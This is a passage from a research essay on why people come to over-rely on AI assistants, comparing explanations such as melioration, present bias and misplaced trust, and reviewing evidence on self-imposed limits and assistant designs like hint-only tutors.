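Checking is the weak point in this argument because it requires the skill that fades. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI support first raised productivity and then gradually weakened their expert judgment. People may also want a skill for reasons that aren't reflected in their output at work. Caosun and Aral mention side projects, understanding things independently, and the freedom to change employers.

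The history of writing gives some support to letting skills go. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that Plato condemned writing as a crutch for memory, and few people now think that literacy diminished human thought. But justified adoption does not explain the chess players' growing reliance very well. Their button showed the best move from the first week, so it had little room to improve, and they had joined a training program to get better at chess.

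### Wanting the relief now

Present bias, one of the motivational causes of melioration, means giving extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Ainslie (2015) reviews evidence that the value of a reward falls with delay along a hyperbola, which in its standard form is

value now = size of reward / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 per day, delegating an email brings relief worth 5 immediately, and writing it brings a benefit worth 8 a day later. At the moment of choice, the relief is worth 5 and the benefit 8/2 = 4, so she delegates. Five days earlier, the same relief is worth 5/6 = 0.83 and the benefit 8/7 = 1.14, so she plans to write the email herself. Someone who had not noticed the benefit of practice would plan to delegate the email and then delegate it.

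According to Ainslie, both pigeons and people reverse their preferences in this way, but the kind of reward matters. People did so when choosing relief from a loud noise, or money with delays of weeks or longer, but not when choosing small sums of money within a single session. This fits the 1993 experiments, in which people ignored the later effect more when saving time than when earning coins.

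A newer version of the Harvard game suggests that confusion matters too. In the first experiment in *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012), 49 people chose between a button worth 10 points and one worth 5. The 10-point button used up the session's limited supply of game units faster, so pressing it throughout earned 530 points, against 750 for the other. The screen showed points and remaining units separately. Over eight sessions, people shifted strongly toward the 5-point button, and paying them by points rather than a flat £4 made no difference. Stillwell and Tunney interpret this as a sign that people hadn't understood earlier versions of the game. But people don't enjoy points the moment they appear on a screen, so impatience had little chance to affect their choices.

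Present bias also makes the evidence on bracketing harder to interpret. If the worker treats today's email as settling what she will do for ten days, the ten days of relief are worth 14.6 in total and the later benefits 16.2, so she now prefers to write. Ainslie argues that willpower works this way, with each choice becoming a test case for later ones. Taking a wider view of her emails could therefore help a worker whose only problem was impatience, so an improvement would not show that narrow bracketing had caused the problem.

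### Knowing that a habit will form

In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, people can form harmful habits without making any mistake. In their model, using something today increases how much a person wants it tomorrow, and the person takes this into account from the start. A rational addict who learned that her AI assistant would triple in price next year would start practicing her writing now.

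Projection bias weakens that response. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin use the term for people's tendency to underestimate how much their tastes will change. A worker who finds writing tolerable today may not foresee how tedious it will seem after six months of getting instant drafts from AI.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested these ideas on about 2,000 American smartphone users. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over a three-week period, and announced this three weeks before the period began. A forward-looking person would have cut down as soon as she heard about the offer, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn.

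People cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks afterward and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so the habit was real. They had predicted these after-effects accurately, yet they hardly changed their behavior between the announcement and the first payment. Their response in that period was 12% of what the model predicts for people without projection bias, and possibly zero.

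These people knew that their current use would affect their later use, but chose as if it would not. Projection bias in Allcott and colleagues' sense is hardly a rival to melioration, because it is so close to a low value of μ, the weight on later effects. Their findings are the best field evidence for the neglect that melioration describes, although they concern phones rather than AI, and a growing desire to use something rather than a loss of skill. Present bias also played a part. In the model, self-control problems accounted for an estimated 31% of the time people spent on these apps, and many participants chose to limit their own use.

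### Habit and the avoidance of effort

Psychologists often use "habit" more narrowly, for an action that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the action is still worthwhile. A worker might click the draft button because a reply box has opened, without comparing her options. Researchers could distinguish her from a meliorator by making the assistant worse. She would keep clicking for a while, but a meliorator would stop once the drafts were no longer the better option.

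Avoiding effort is harder to separate from melioration, because the email example already subtracts effort from each payoff. But people may also misjudge the payoff itself. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioral study in which tasks felt shorter with AI because they took less effort. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate what AI gains them on simple tasks. Someone who delegates because she wrongly believes it saves time is misjudging the immediate payoff rather than neglecting later effects, and she would discover the mistake by timing the tasks.

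### Accepting wrong answers

People may also rely on AI because they trust it too much. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

Participants answered seven questions that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

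In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The best-known figure from this work is that people accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time when they had opened the chat, a condition that Dolan (2026) correctly states in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions where the chatbot was wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, or about 42% of all such questions. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, overruled it and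 answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time.

Even these figures overstate how often the chatbot misled people, because it gave the same wrong answers that the questions were designed to suggest, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the faulty chatbot affected only the people who opened it, their accuracy fell by roughly 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

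In the third experiment, a bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart. In the second experiment, time pressure lowered accuracy without clearly changing how well people distinguished good advice from bad.

Shaw and Nave don't think surrender is necessarily irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. A chatbot that is wrong half the time is far less reliable than most people have reason to expect. Each person answered only seven questions, and their choices had no later effect on their own ability, so the experiments can't show whether acceptance grows with use or whether people neglect an internality.

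### Pressure from employers and competitors

Some people delegate to AI because someone else wants the output. Caosun and Aral describe firms that mandate AI use, set production targets nobody could meet without it, or design work so that delegating is the easiest option. An MIT Sloan article uses the term "AI gravity" for the constant pressure to hand over more thinking for efficiency. In finance, messages per user rose 45%, and Melas-Kyriazi suggests an arms race in which once one firm gains a trading edge from AI, the others have to follow.

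Developers can unintentionally encourage reliance on AI. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training assistants on immediate user satisfaction risks favoring instant gratification over long-term welfare. If so, the immediate benefit of delegating grows while users still don't see the later effect.

If a worker delegates to AI only because her employer pressures her to, we would expect her to write her own letters at home. The chess players had no employer and trained in their own time, so employer pressure can't explain their growing use of AI, though they may have felt a little competitive pressure from the leaderboard.

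### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ more in how people would respond to a change than in the usage they predict. The table shows the response each explanation predicts when only one thing changes. "Less" means less delegation.

| Explanation | People see the later effect | The effect appears sooner | People can buy a restriction | Later unaided skill pays more | The AI stops improving |
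|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melioration, effect unnoticed | Less | Less | No demand | Little change | Use keeps rising |
| Narrow bracketing, effect known | Less, if they see the total | Less | Demand once they see the total | Little change | Use keeps rising |
| Justified adoption | No change | Little change | No demand | Less | Use levels off |
| Present bias | Little change | Less | Demand, if they foresee temptation | Little change if payment is distant | Use may keep rising as skill fades |
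| Projection bias | Little change if they already know | Less | Little demand | Little change | Use keeps rising |
| Rational addiction | No change | Little change | No demand | Less, even before payment starts | Use follows a planned path |
| Habit | Little change | Little change | Some demand | Slow change | Use levels off, but persists if the AI worsens |
| Avoiding effort | Little change | Little change | No demand | Less, if pay covers the effort | Use levels off |
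| Misplaced trust | No change unless errors show too | No change | No demand | More checking | Use levels off or falls |
| Outside pressure | No change | No change | Demand for a rule that binds everyone | Less, if the employer pays | Use follows competitors |

The fourth change is easy to get wrong in practice, because paying people for later skill differs from paying them to work unaided now. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested payment for unaided work. A flat bonus for solving a problem themselves cut participants' reliance from 73% to 30% on problems where the AI was better, while a bonus that varied with the value of human input cut it only to 52%. Some participants said they agreed with the AI but solved problems themselves purely for the money. A bonus for unaided work changes the current payoffs, so meliorators should respond to it as readily as anyone else.

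The last column also needs careful interpretation, because use can rise for some time after an AI stops improving even if every user behaves sensibly. Cursor's developers, for example, took over a month to bring harder tasks to better models.

### Two workers with the same usage curve

Narrow bracketing and present bias can produce the same behavior. Suppose Dana and Erin face the payoffs from the first email example, where delegating one more email gains 4 − 4x points now and loses 2 + 4x points over the next 20 emails. Dana is patient but considers only the current email and the next ten. Erin considers every later email but counts later points at half their value.

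Dana sees ten of the 20 affected emails and so counts half the cost. Erin sees the whole cost and halves it. Each of them delegates until

4 − 4x = ½ × (2 + 4x)

which gives x = 0.5. Starting from no delegation, both hand over their first ten emails and then about every second one. Nobody could tell them apart from their usage records.

Changing the averaging window distinguishes Dana from Erin. A longer window spreads the same total loss over more emails, so Dana considers less of it, while Erin's discount stays the same.

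| Averaging window | Dana delegates | Erin delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 emails | 25% | 50% |
| 20 emails | 50% | 50% |
| 200 emails | 93% | 50% |

Erin's column stays constant because she discounts every later email by the same amount, however distant it is. If her discounting followed Ainslie's hyperbola, she would also delegate more if the longer window pushed the harm further into the future. An experiment therefore has to vary the number of choices in the window separately from the time they take.

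### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could do this online by giving people short texts to type. For each text, participants would either spend about a minute typing it or hand it to a simulated assistant that never changes and that they know is right nine times in ten. Delegating would bring immediate relief from typing, which tempts people more than small sums of money do. It would also make each of the following texts take slightly longer to type or check, and the total time added would be the same in every version of the experiment.

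| Version | Texts in the averaging window | Time they span |
|---|---|---|
| Few texts, short time | 10 | One hour, with pauses |
| Many texts, short time | 50 | One hour |
| Few texts, long time | 10 | Five days |

Within each version, a third of the participants would learn nothing about the later effect. Another third would learn how much one request adds to each later text, and the final third would learn the total it adds over the whole window. The study would need 720 people, 80 in each of the nine groups, and would take about four weeks.

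If narrow bracketing drives delegation, people who know only the harm per text should delegate more when the hour contains 50 texts than when it contains ten. Telling them the total harm should remove this difference. Present-biased people should delegate more when the harm is spread over five days, and knowing the total should help them much less than it helps narrow bracketers. If people haven't noticed the harm, telling them either the harm per text or the total should reduce delegation. If adoption is justified, people who know the total should already delegate close to the best share of texts in every version. Trust and outside pressure can't explain differences between the groups, because everyone uses the same assistant and there is no employer.

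The researchers could also ask participants on the first day how much they intend to delegate in the final week. Present-biased people should plan to delegate less than they eventually do. The experiment would show how people choose when delegation has a later effect, but not how quickly real writing skill fades, because the effect is artificial.

No published study seems to have combined these elements with an AI assistant. Herrnstein and colleagues varied the averaging window and the hints in separate experiments, and in their tasks a longer window meant both more choices and a longer wait, so their results can't distinguish Dana from Erin. Caosun and Aral propose randomly varying how intensively workers in a firm use AI and testing their unaided performance every six months. That would measure the loss of skill on real work, but it wouldn't show why people delegate as much as they do.

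## Do limits that people set for themselves in advance help?

Besides restricting people, a limit set in advance widens their choice bracket by replacing many small decisions with one large one. If the office worker decides on Sunday to delegate at most ten of the coming week's 40 emails, she has to think about all 40 together.

It could help both Dana and Erin, the two workers with the same usage curve, though for different reasons. Each delegates half her emails when a quarter would be best. Dana looks only a few emails ahead, and setting a limit for next month makes her look at the whole month. Erin already considers every email but counts later points at half their value. When she decides about today's email, she halves the later cost but not the immediate gain. When she sets a limit for next month, the gain also lies in the future, so she halves both:

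½ × (4 − 4x) = ½ × (2 + 4x)

The halves cancel, and she chooses x = 0.25, the best share.

### Why a meliorator would not ask for a limit

A worker who hasn't noticed the later effect has no reason to restrict herself, because a limit seems only to take away her better option. In the example where the assistant's lead grows, each email the limit makes her write seems to lose her 2 points when she first gets the assistant and 4 points once she delegates everything, so the limit looks least attractive when she most needs it.

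People who know about the later effect may also refuse. Pugatch, Schroeder and Wilson (2022), in *Study More Tomorrow*, offered economics students at Oregon State University a contract to attend free tutoring if they scored below 80% on the midterm exam. Students who signed and then broke the contract lost half or all of their chances in a draw for two $80 textbook scholarships. In simplified notation, their model predicts that a student will sign if

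Δ × b / (1 − π − Δ) ≥ p

Here π is how likely she thinks she is to study without the contract, Δ is how much she expects the contract to raise that probability, b is the net benefit she sees in studying, and p is the penalty. Suppose π is 50% and b is 2. If she expects the contract to raise her chance of studying to 80%, she will accept a penalty of up to 0.3 × 2 / 0.2 = 3. If she expects it to raise her chance to only 60%, she will accept at most 0.5. If she is sure the contract would change nothing, Δ is zero and she won't accept any penalty. A meliorator won't sign however well the contract works, because she leaves out the later benefit of studying, which makes b negative for her.

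Only 10% of the students who got the offer signed. The penalty is unlikely to have deterred the rest, since two $80 prizes shared among the study's 861 students come to about 19 cents per student. Students who thought tutoring very useful were more likely to sign, as the model predicts. Students who said they tended to procrastinate were no more likely to sign, nor were those whose answers about money showed present bias.

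People often decline commitments that would limit their own later choices. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites a list of 14 studies of commitments with penalties, in which the share of people who accepted ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%. It also cites a 2019 finding that people with the most time-inconsistent preferences are the least likely to want commitment.

### Limits on phone apps

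Many more people used limits in the smartphone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Some people could override a limit at once, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and a fifth of them could not override it at all. Limits were optional, but in the last weeks of the 12-week study, 78% of people with the tool still had limits that would have restricted their earlier use.

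| | Optional limits | Temporary payments |
|---|---|---|
| What people got | A free tool for 12 weeks | $2.50 per hour of reduced use for three weeks |
| Change in daily use of the targeted apps | −22 minutes | −56 minutes |
| Change after the payments ended | Does not apply | −19 minutes for three weeks, then −12 |
| Change in use of other phone apps | +12 minutes | None detected |
| Reported change on other devices | +4 minutes | −8 minutes |

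The payments changed the immediate payoff, and the drop in use that remained after they ended reflects habit. The limits came with no payment, so their effect suggests that people had been using these apps more than they wanted to and partly knew it. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks.

If applied to people's earlier use, the limits would have cut it by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was only 22 minutes, or 16%, mainly because people overrode their limits. The reduction was still 19 minutes in the final week. However, the surveys had guided people to set limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that the tool alone would have reduced use by less. Their model predicts a long-run reduction of 48 minutes a day if people had no self-control problems, since lower use also weakens the habit. The 48-minute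 figure is an extrapolation, because the limits' effect shrank slightly during the experiment instead of growing.

### What people do instead

People spent about half of the time that the limits saved on other apps. In a classroom experiment, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, found a possible substitution of another kind. They asked about half of 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University to download Pocket Points, an app that gives students shopping discounts for keeping their phones locked in class. Students could delete the app immediately or unlock their phones at any time. The request raised the share who used the app at least once by 25 percentage points.

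Students who got the request felt 0.13 SD less distracted by their phones in class, but they also spent less time studying on campus. Perhaps they had learned enough in class to need less study, or felt they had earned a break. Their grades were 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, which could be due to chance. A 2023 draft by Aksoy and colleagues reported a clearer gain after leaving out failed and incomplete courses, but that is a weaker test because the app could have affected who failed.

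The app combined a limit with a reward, so the experiment can't show what the limit would have done alone. Students who said their phones distracted them were no more likely than other students to use the app, and impatient students were less likely to use it.

Demand for limits matched the need for them better in an online game. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2018) let players limit their own play. About 25% did so, mostly those who had played longest and most often. Offering the limits made sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but players stayed with the game for 5.5% more weeks. If these averages can be multiplied, total playing time fell by only about 4%. Acland and Chow suggest that limits made the game more rewarding. The small drop needn't mean that the limits failed. An AI user who would do best to delegate a quarter of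 her emails might likewise keep the assistant longer if she used it less.

### Paying too much or too little

People can also restrict themselves more than they need to. In *Too much commitment?*, Ek and Samahita (2023) paid 409 Americans to copy blurry Greek letters alongside distracting YouTube videos. Before the videos appeared in the paid task, people could offer up to a dollar for a chance to have them removed. The researchers granted few of these requests, so they could compare what 383 people had offered with the pay they then lost with the videos present.

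About 60% of all participants offered nothing. Of those who faced the videos, 19% had offered more than their lost pay justified and 48% had offered less. Ek and Samahita calculate that the total loss from offering too little was nearly five times the loss from offering too much. When they also allowed for the effort of resisting the videos, 17% had offered too much and 24% too little.

These results depend heavily on an adjustment for practice. People copied more letters in the second round than in the first, even with the videos there, so Ek and Samahita subtracted the average improvement of the 26 people who had avoided the videos. Without this adjustment, 29% had offered too much and 16% too little. Some adjustment makes sense, but the researchers hadn't planned it, and 26 people who had all offered money to avoid the videos are a weak basis for deciding which mistake is more common.

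Ek and Samahita also describe an experiment by Marotta and Acquisti with an app that blocked social media. People who had to use it worked more productively and earned more. When use was optional, only a minority used it, and the researchers found no effect. An effective limit can therefore achieve little if the people who would benefit don't choose it.

### A guardrail that students could switch off

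The best-documented AI case involves a restriction that people could remove. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, added an AI assistant to one weekly lab in a large introductory programming course. By default, it explained concepts but wouldn't write code. Students could remove this restriction with a "See Solution" button, and were told they were welcome to use it.

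Half of the 885 students never pressed the button, 36% pressed it for one or two of the three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. On supervised exams, students who never pressed it averaged 73, those who pressed it for one problem averaged 72, those who pressed it for two averaged 73, and those who pressed it for all three averaged 66. Weaker students probably needed solutions more often, so the last group's lower average doesn't show that the solutions harmed them.

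The most common reason students gave for removing the guardrail was that they wanted help when stuck or a way to check their work. These students were trying to learn. One used the answer to "work backwards", and others compared it with their own solution to see another way to write the code. Others blamed weak self-control. One said, "I honestly just got lazy", and another asked the instructors not to "give us the option to be lazy", in effect asking someone else for a precommitment. Some blamed time pressure, although students who started on the last day were no more likely to press the button than students overall.

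The restricted assistant also didn't receive the problem description, while the version behind the button did, so some students may have switched just to get a useful answer. The researchers set the guardrail, so the study shows how students treated someone else's default rather than a limit they had set for themselves.

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students, and 54.9% wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. The survey and the programming lab involved different students, and half of those in the lab never pressed the button. Both studies could therefore include a similar group who do what they say, so together they don't show that students ask for restrictions and then evade them.

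### Rules that students write for themselves

Less evidence supports self-set rules for AI use. In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026), programming students wrote down when they would and wouldn't use AI, then reviewed these contracts during the semester. One student reported always remembering "the rules I set for myself" when considering AI. But 46 of 185 students (25%) started with an established approach, and students who already had a system found that the contract only confirmed it. The researchers concluded that contracts help students start new behaviors but don't change existing habits.

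If that is right, the best time to set a limit is soon after getting an assistant. Huang and Vishnoi's model has a similar implication, because in it, a learner who already relies heavily on AI needs a larger correction. But new users have had the least chance to notice any effects that appear later.

Some students invent stricter rules. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes programming students who built a solution before letting AI check it, wrote the logic themselves and delegated only the syntax, or withheld part of a problem so that they would have to reason it out. Others, who had used a course assistant with a limited budget of hints, said that even at home, where nothing limited their questions, they would first consider whether each one deserved a hint. The budget had made it visible that each request used up a hint, much like the charge λ in Huang and Vishnoi's model.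 Most students valued becoming aware of their reliance, but awareness alone did not change how they worked.

The obvious weak point of attempt-first rules is deciding when an attempt has failed. One of the computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) tried problems alone at first but relied on AI after getting stuck. Several students believed that AI was harming their learning but felt powerless to cut down. One student's shame and guilt lasted "maybe a couple of days". A private rule may not be enough for these students, because they have to enforce it on themselves.

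A promise to someone else might work better than a limit people set for themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked 50 survey participants to agree to work without AI. None were suspected of using it, compared with 8% of people who weren't asked, but with so few people this difference could be chance. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to set their own AI quota or a rule to try tasks themselves first, and later tested everyone's unaided performance.

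### Days without AI

Researchers have tested complete breaks from AI, but they usually paid people to take them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and paid them at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% complied fully.

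They became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD, and some described asking friends or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break, they reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, although a small difference could also be hard to detect in this smaller subset.

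The two-week group also felt 0.18 SD more competent at the follow-up, but Zhao and colleagues did not test anyone's skills. Two weeks is a better trial of unaided work than an afternoon, but it may be too short if the skill takes months to recover. Zhao and colleagues think complete abstention is unlikely to be practical or desirable, given how useful AI is.

In a smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go four working days without AI and analyzed the diaries of ten. Some discovered that they had been delegating tasks central to their profession. One developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". But a graduate student decided that, as a researcher, she didn't need to invest in coding. A break can therefore help people work out which skills they want to keep, even if it is too short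 to restore them.

Some participants also postponed work until they could use AI again, or accepted lower quality. Another participant said that she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due. In the email example, the worker could obey a ban from Monday to Thursday by postponing ten emails until Friday and then delegating them all, but would get no practice.

### Limiting a tool that also does useful work

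The phone and game studies show that some people will restrict themselves and that voluntary limits can modestly reduce use, but they provide much less evidence about whether people would want to limit a work tool. Allcott and colleagues' participants wanted to cut their Facebook use by 22% on average, but didn't want to change their use of email, news or maps. People may see an AI assistant as more like email than Facebook. In Milton and colleagues' survey, even the young chatbot users who called themselves dependent typically denied relying on chatbots too much.

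A needless limit also does more harm at work than on a phone. People in the phone experiment gave up almost an hour of use a day for $2.50 per hour, so much of that time was worth little to them. Suppose the office worker caps her delegation at one email in four, and the payoffs are those from the first email example. If the internality is real, the cap raises her average to 8.25 points, from the 6 she would get by delegating everything. If delegation has no later effect, a delegated email is always worth 12 points and an unaided one 8, so the cap lowers her average from 12 to 9. With these invented numbers, she should set the cap only if she thinks the internality is at least 57% likely to be real.

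Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. According to research cited in *SwitchTube* (2026), digital self-control tools generally reduce screen time more when they are stricter or harder to bypass. But *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) points out that fixed rules for an app or website block useful and distracting activity alike, which often frustrates users. With an AI assistant, a worker may mix useful help and overreliance in the same conversation, asking it to explain a contract and then having it write a reply she could have written herself for practice.

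She could limit which tasks she gives the AI instead of how many requests she makes. For instance, she could draft every difficult client reply herself and delegate routine confirmations freely. This fits the model by Yang and colleagues, in which the AI has the same immediate advantage on tasks that teach a lot as on tasks that teach almost nothing. But a blocker that only counts requests can't enforce such a rule. She would have to decide which emails are difficult, often when she most wants to hand one over.

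## Can the design of an assistant prevent overreliance?

Limits that people set for themselves help only those who want them, and a worker who hasn't noticed any harm won't set one. The company that builds her assistant can change how the assistant works even if she doesn't ask.

A designer can make delegating less attractive at the moment of choice, for instance by adding a delay or an extra click. A designer can also reduce the later harm by having the assistant give hints instead of answers, or explanations that teach. A third approach is to decide for the user when help is available. The table applies each approach to the first email example, where x is the share of the worker's last 20 emails that she delegated, and she always chooses whichever option is worth more to her now.

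| Design | Delegated email | Unaided email | Share she delegates | Average per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 12 − 6x | 8 − 2x | 100% | 6 |
| Delay that costs her 3 points | 9 − 6x | 8 − 2x | 25% | 7.5 |
| Half the later harm | 12 − 3x | 8 − x | 100% | 9 |
| Help with one email in four | 12 − 6x | 8 − 2x | 25% | 8.25 |

With the delay, the worker delegates the best share of her emails but loses 3 points on each one she delegates, so she averages less than the 8 points she earned without an assistant. Friction can undo the damage in this example, but no delay, longer or shorter, can raise her average above 8. This is because a meliorator stops delegating more when delegated and unaided emails are worth the same to her, and an unaided email is never worth more than 8 points.

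If the design halves the later harm, she still delegates everything, but she averages 9 points, close to the best possible 9.125. She needs no foresight, because the option that earns more points now is nearly always the right one. In practice, though, a hint leaves her with more work than a finished draft, so hints also lower the immediate benefit.

Rationing the assistant's help doesn't waste the user's time, but someone has to know how much help to allow. In the chess experiment, players who got only automatic alerts improved about twice as much as those who could also ask for the best move.

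### Hints instead of answers

Before the chess experiment, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani tested a hint-giving tutor at a high school in Turkey. They and their colleagues report the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025. An early version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

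Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both practice and exam scores counted toward students' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had a plain chat assistant built on GPT-4, and the third had a guarded tutor built on the same model. The researchers instructed the guarded tutor to ask for the student's work so far and then give hints, never the full solution. Their instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

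| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 assistant | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

After adjustment for students' earlier grades and other differences, the plain assistant raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, while students with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice. A simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance puts the plain assistant's exam drop at 3.5 points, or about 11%. The guardrails prevented this harm, but students with the guarded tutor did no measurably better on the exam than the control group.

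The two assistants differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the solution they revealed. The plain assistant answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, whereas the guarded tutor had the solutions. If wrong answers had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones the plain assistant got wrong. The researchers found no sign of this for errors of reasoning, and only weak evidence for arithmetic errors. Copying is therefore a more likely cause than wrong answers, although nobody tested a plain assistant that had the solutions or a guarded one that didn't. Today's models rarely fail at school mathematics, so students who copy from one would now get correct answers more reliably during practice.

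Students' first messages to the plain assistant also suggest copying. In each session, between about half and two-thirds of these messages only repeated the problem or asked for the answer. The share was 67% in the first session and 62% in the last, so it did not rise as melioration would predict. Students relied on the assistant heavily from the start. With the guarded tutor, they gradually asked for answers less, and by the fourth session their most common first message was their own attempt at the problem.

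Students couldn't tell how the assistants had affected them. Those who had used the plain assistant did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who had used the guarded one overestimated how well they had done. A company that relied on user ratings would have missed the harm.

### Making students read first

Fischer and colleagues expected students to learn more if they had to read a text before asking an AI about it. In a Berlin laboratory, they gave students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook for a test that paid €0.25 per correct answer. Some students had only the text. Others could also use an AI tutor that drew on the course material, either throughout or only after the first ten minutes.

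The overall gain of 0.23 SD came mostly from students with AI access throughout, who scored 0.34 SD above the control group. Students who had to wait for access scored 0.13 SD above it, a difference that could be due to chance. The 0.21 SD gap between the two AI groups is marginally significant (p = 0.066). This is weak evidence that waiting lowered scores, and it doesn't support making students wait.

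Students with free access still read the text, for 5.7 minutes on average before sending a first message, and then asked more questions as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues suggest that questions had piled up while these students read.

The students thought it best to read for about 15 to 17 minutes before using AI. If they had set their own limits, they might well have chosen a stricter rule than the one that seemed to hold their classmates back.

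The guarded tutor in Turkey restricted the kind of help students could get, while the rule in Berlin restricted when they could get it, which may explain why the two results look contradictory. Besides delaying help, the Berlin rule left students with ten fewer minutes of AI access.

What students could delegate probably matters more. A Turkish student could copy an answer during practice and get credit for it, whereas a student in Berlin had no finished work to hand in and earned money only from the later test, so she had little to gain from letting the tutor do the thinking. The students' age, the subject and the AI's accuracy also differed, and nobody has varied these one at a time. My email worker would be closer to the Turkish students, because her assistant produces exactly what she has to send.

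Free access also didn't help every student in Berlin. The gains were clearest among students who said they rarely procrastinated and didn't mind being bored. Fischer and colleagues call these comparisons only suggestive, but if they hold up, the people most likely to overuse an assistant may gain the least from free access to it.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people who are about to accept an answer too quickly. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made people decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for the advice, or click to see it. People followed wrong advice less often than when they just saw it with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

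Ibrahim and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as an extra click, a disclaimer, or a statement of what the model can't do. They also want models to express uncertainty in words, since users tend to take a plain statement as a confident one.

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organization, ran an experiment comparing several ways of offering AI advice (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). It gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of problems that people often get wrong. One group had no AI, and another could click to chat with one. BIT describes a third group as seeing AI advice by default, but people in it had to send the AI at least one message before they could answer. The fourth group had the same requirement, but its AI asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

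In one problem, people had paid to book a meeting room and then found a better one for free. In another, they were taxi drivers who had taken the more reliable of two routes and been unlucky. The table shows how much a large payment already made, or one piece of bad luck, changed people's choices. Smaller numbers mean better decisions.

| Group | Finished the study | Effect of having paid more for the room | Effect of one unlucky trip |
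|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 29 points | 32 points |
| AI on request | 83% | 23 points | 26 points |
| AI required | 70% | 16 points | 10 points |
| Reflective AI required | 65% | 24 points | 25 points |

Only the group that had to consult the answer-giving AI did significantly better than the group without AI on these two problems. That group was also far less influenced by a random number when estimating how many babies are born in the US each day. The reflective AI did not clearly improve any of these decisions, but it made people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent.

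Reflection may still help against uncritical acceptance. The AI's advice on these problems was mostly sound, so following it was usually a good idea. The exception was a choice of magazine subscriptions that included a decoy, an option meant only to make the most expensive one look like a bargain. Here the AI's advice was muddled. The decoy cut the share of people who chose the cheap subscription by 10 percentage points without AI, 30 points with the answer-giving AI and 17 points with the reflective one. The reflective AI therefore did less damage than the answer-giving one when the advice was bad, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single problem.

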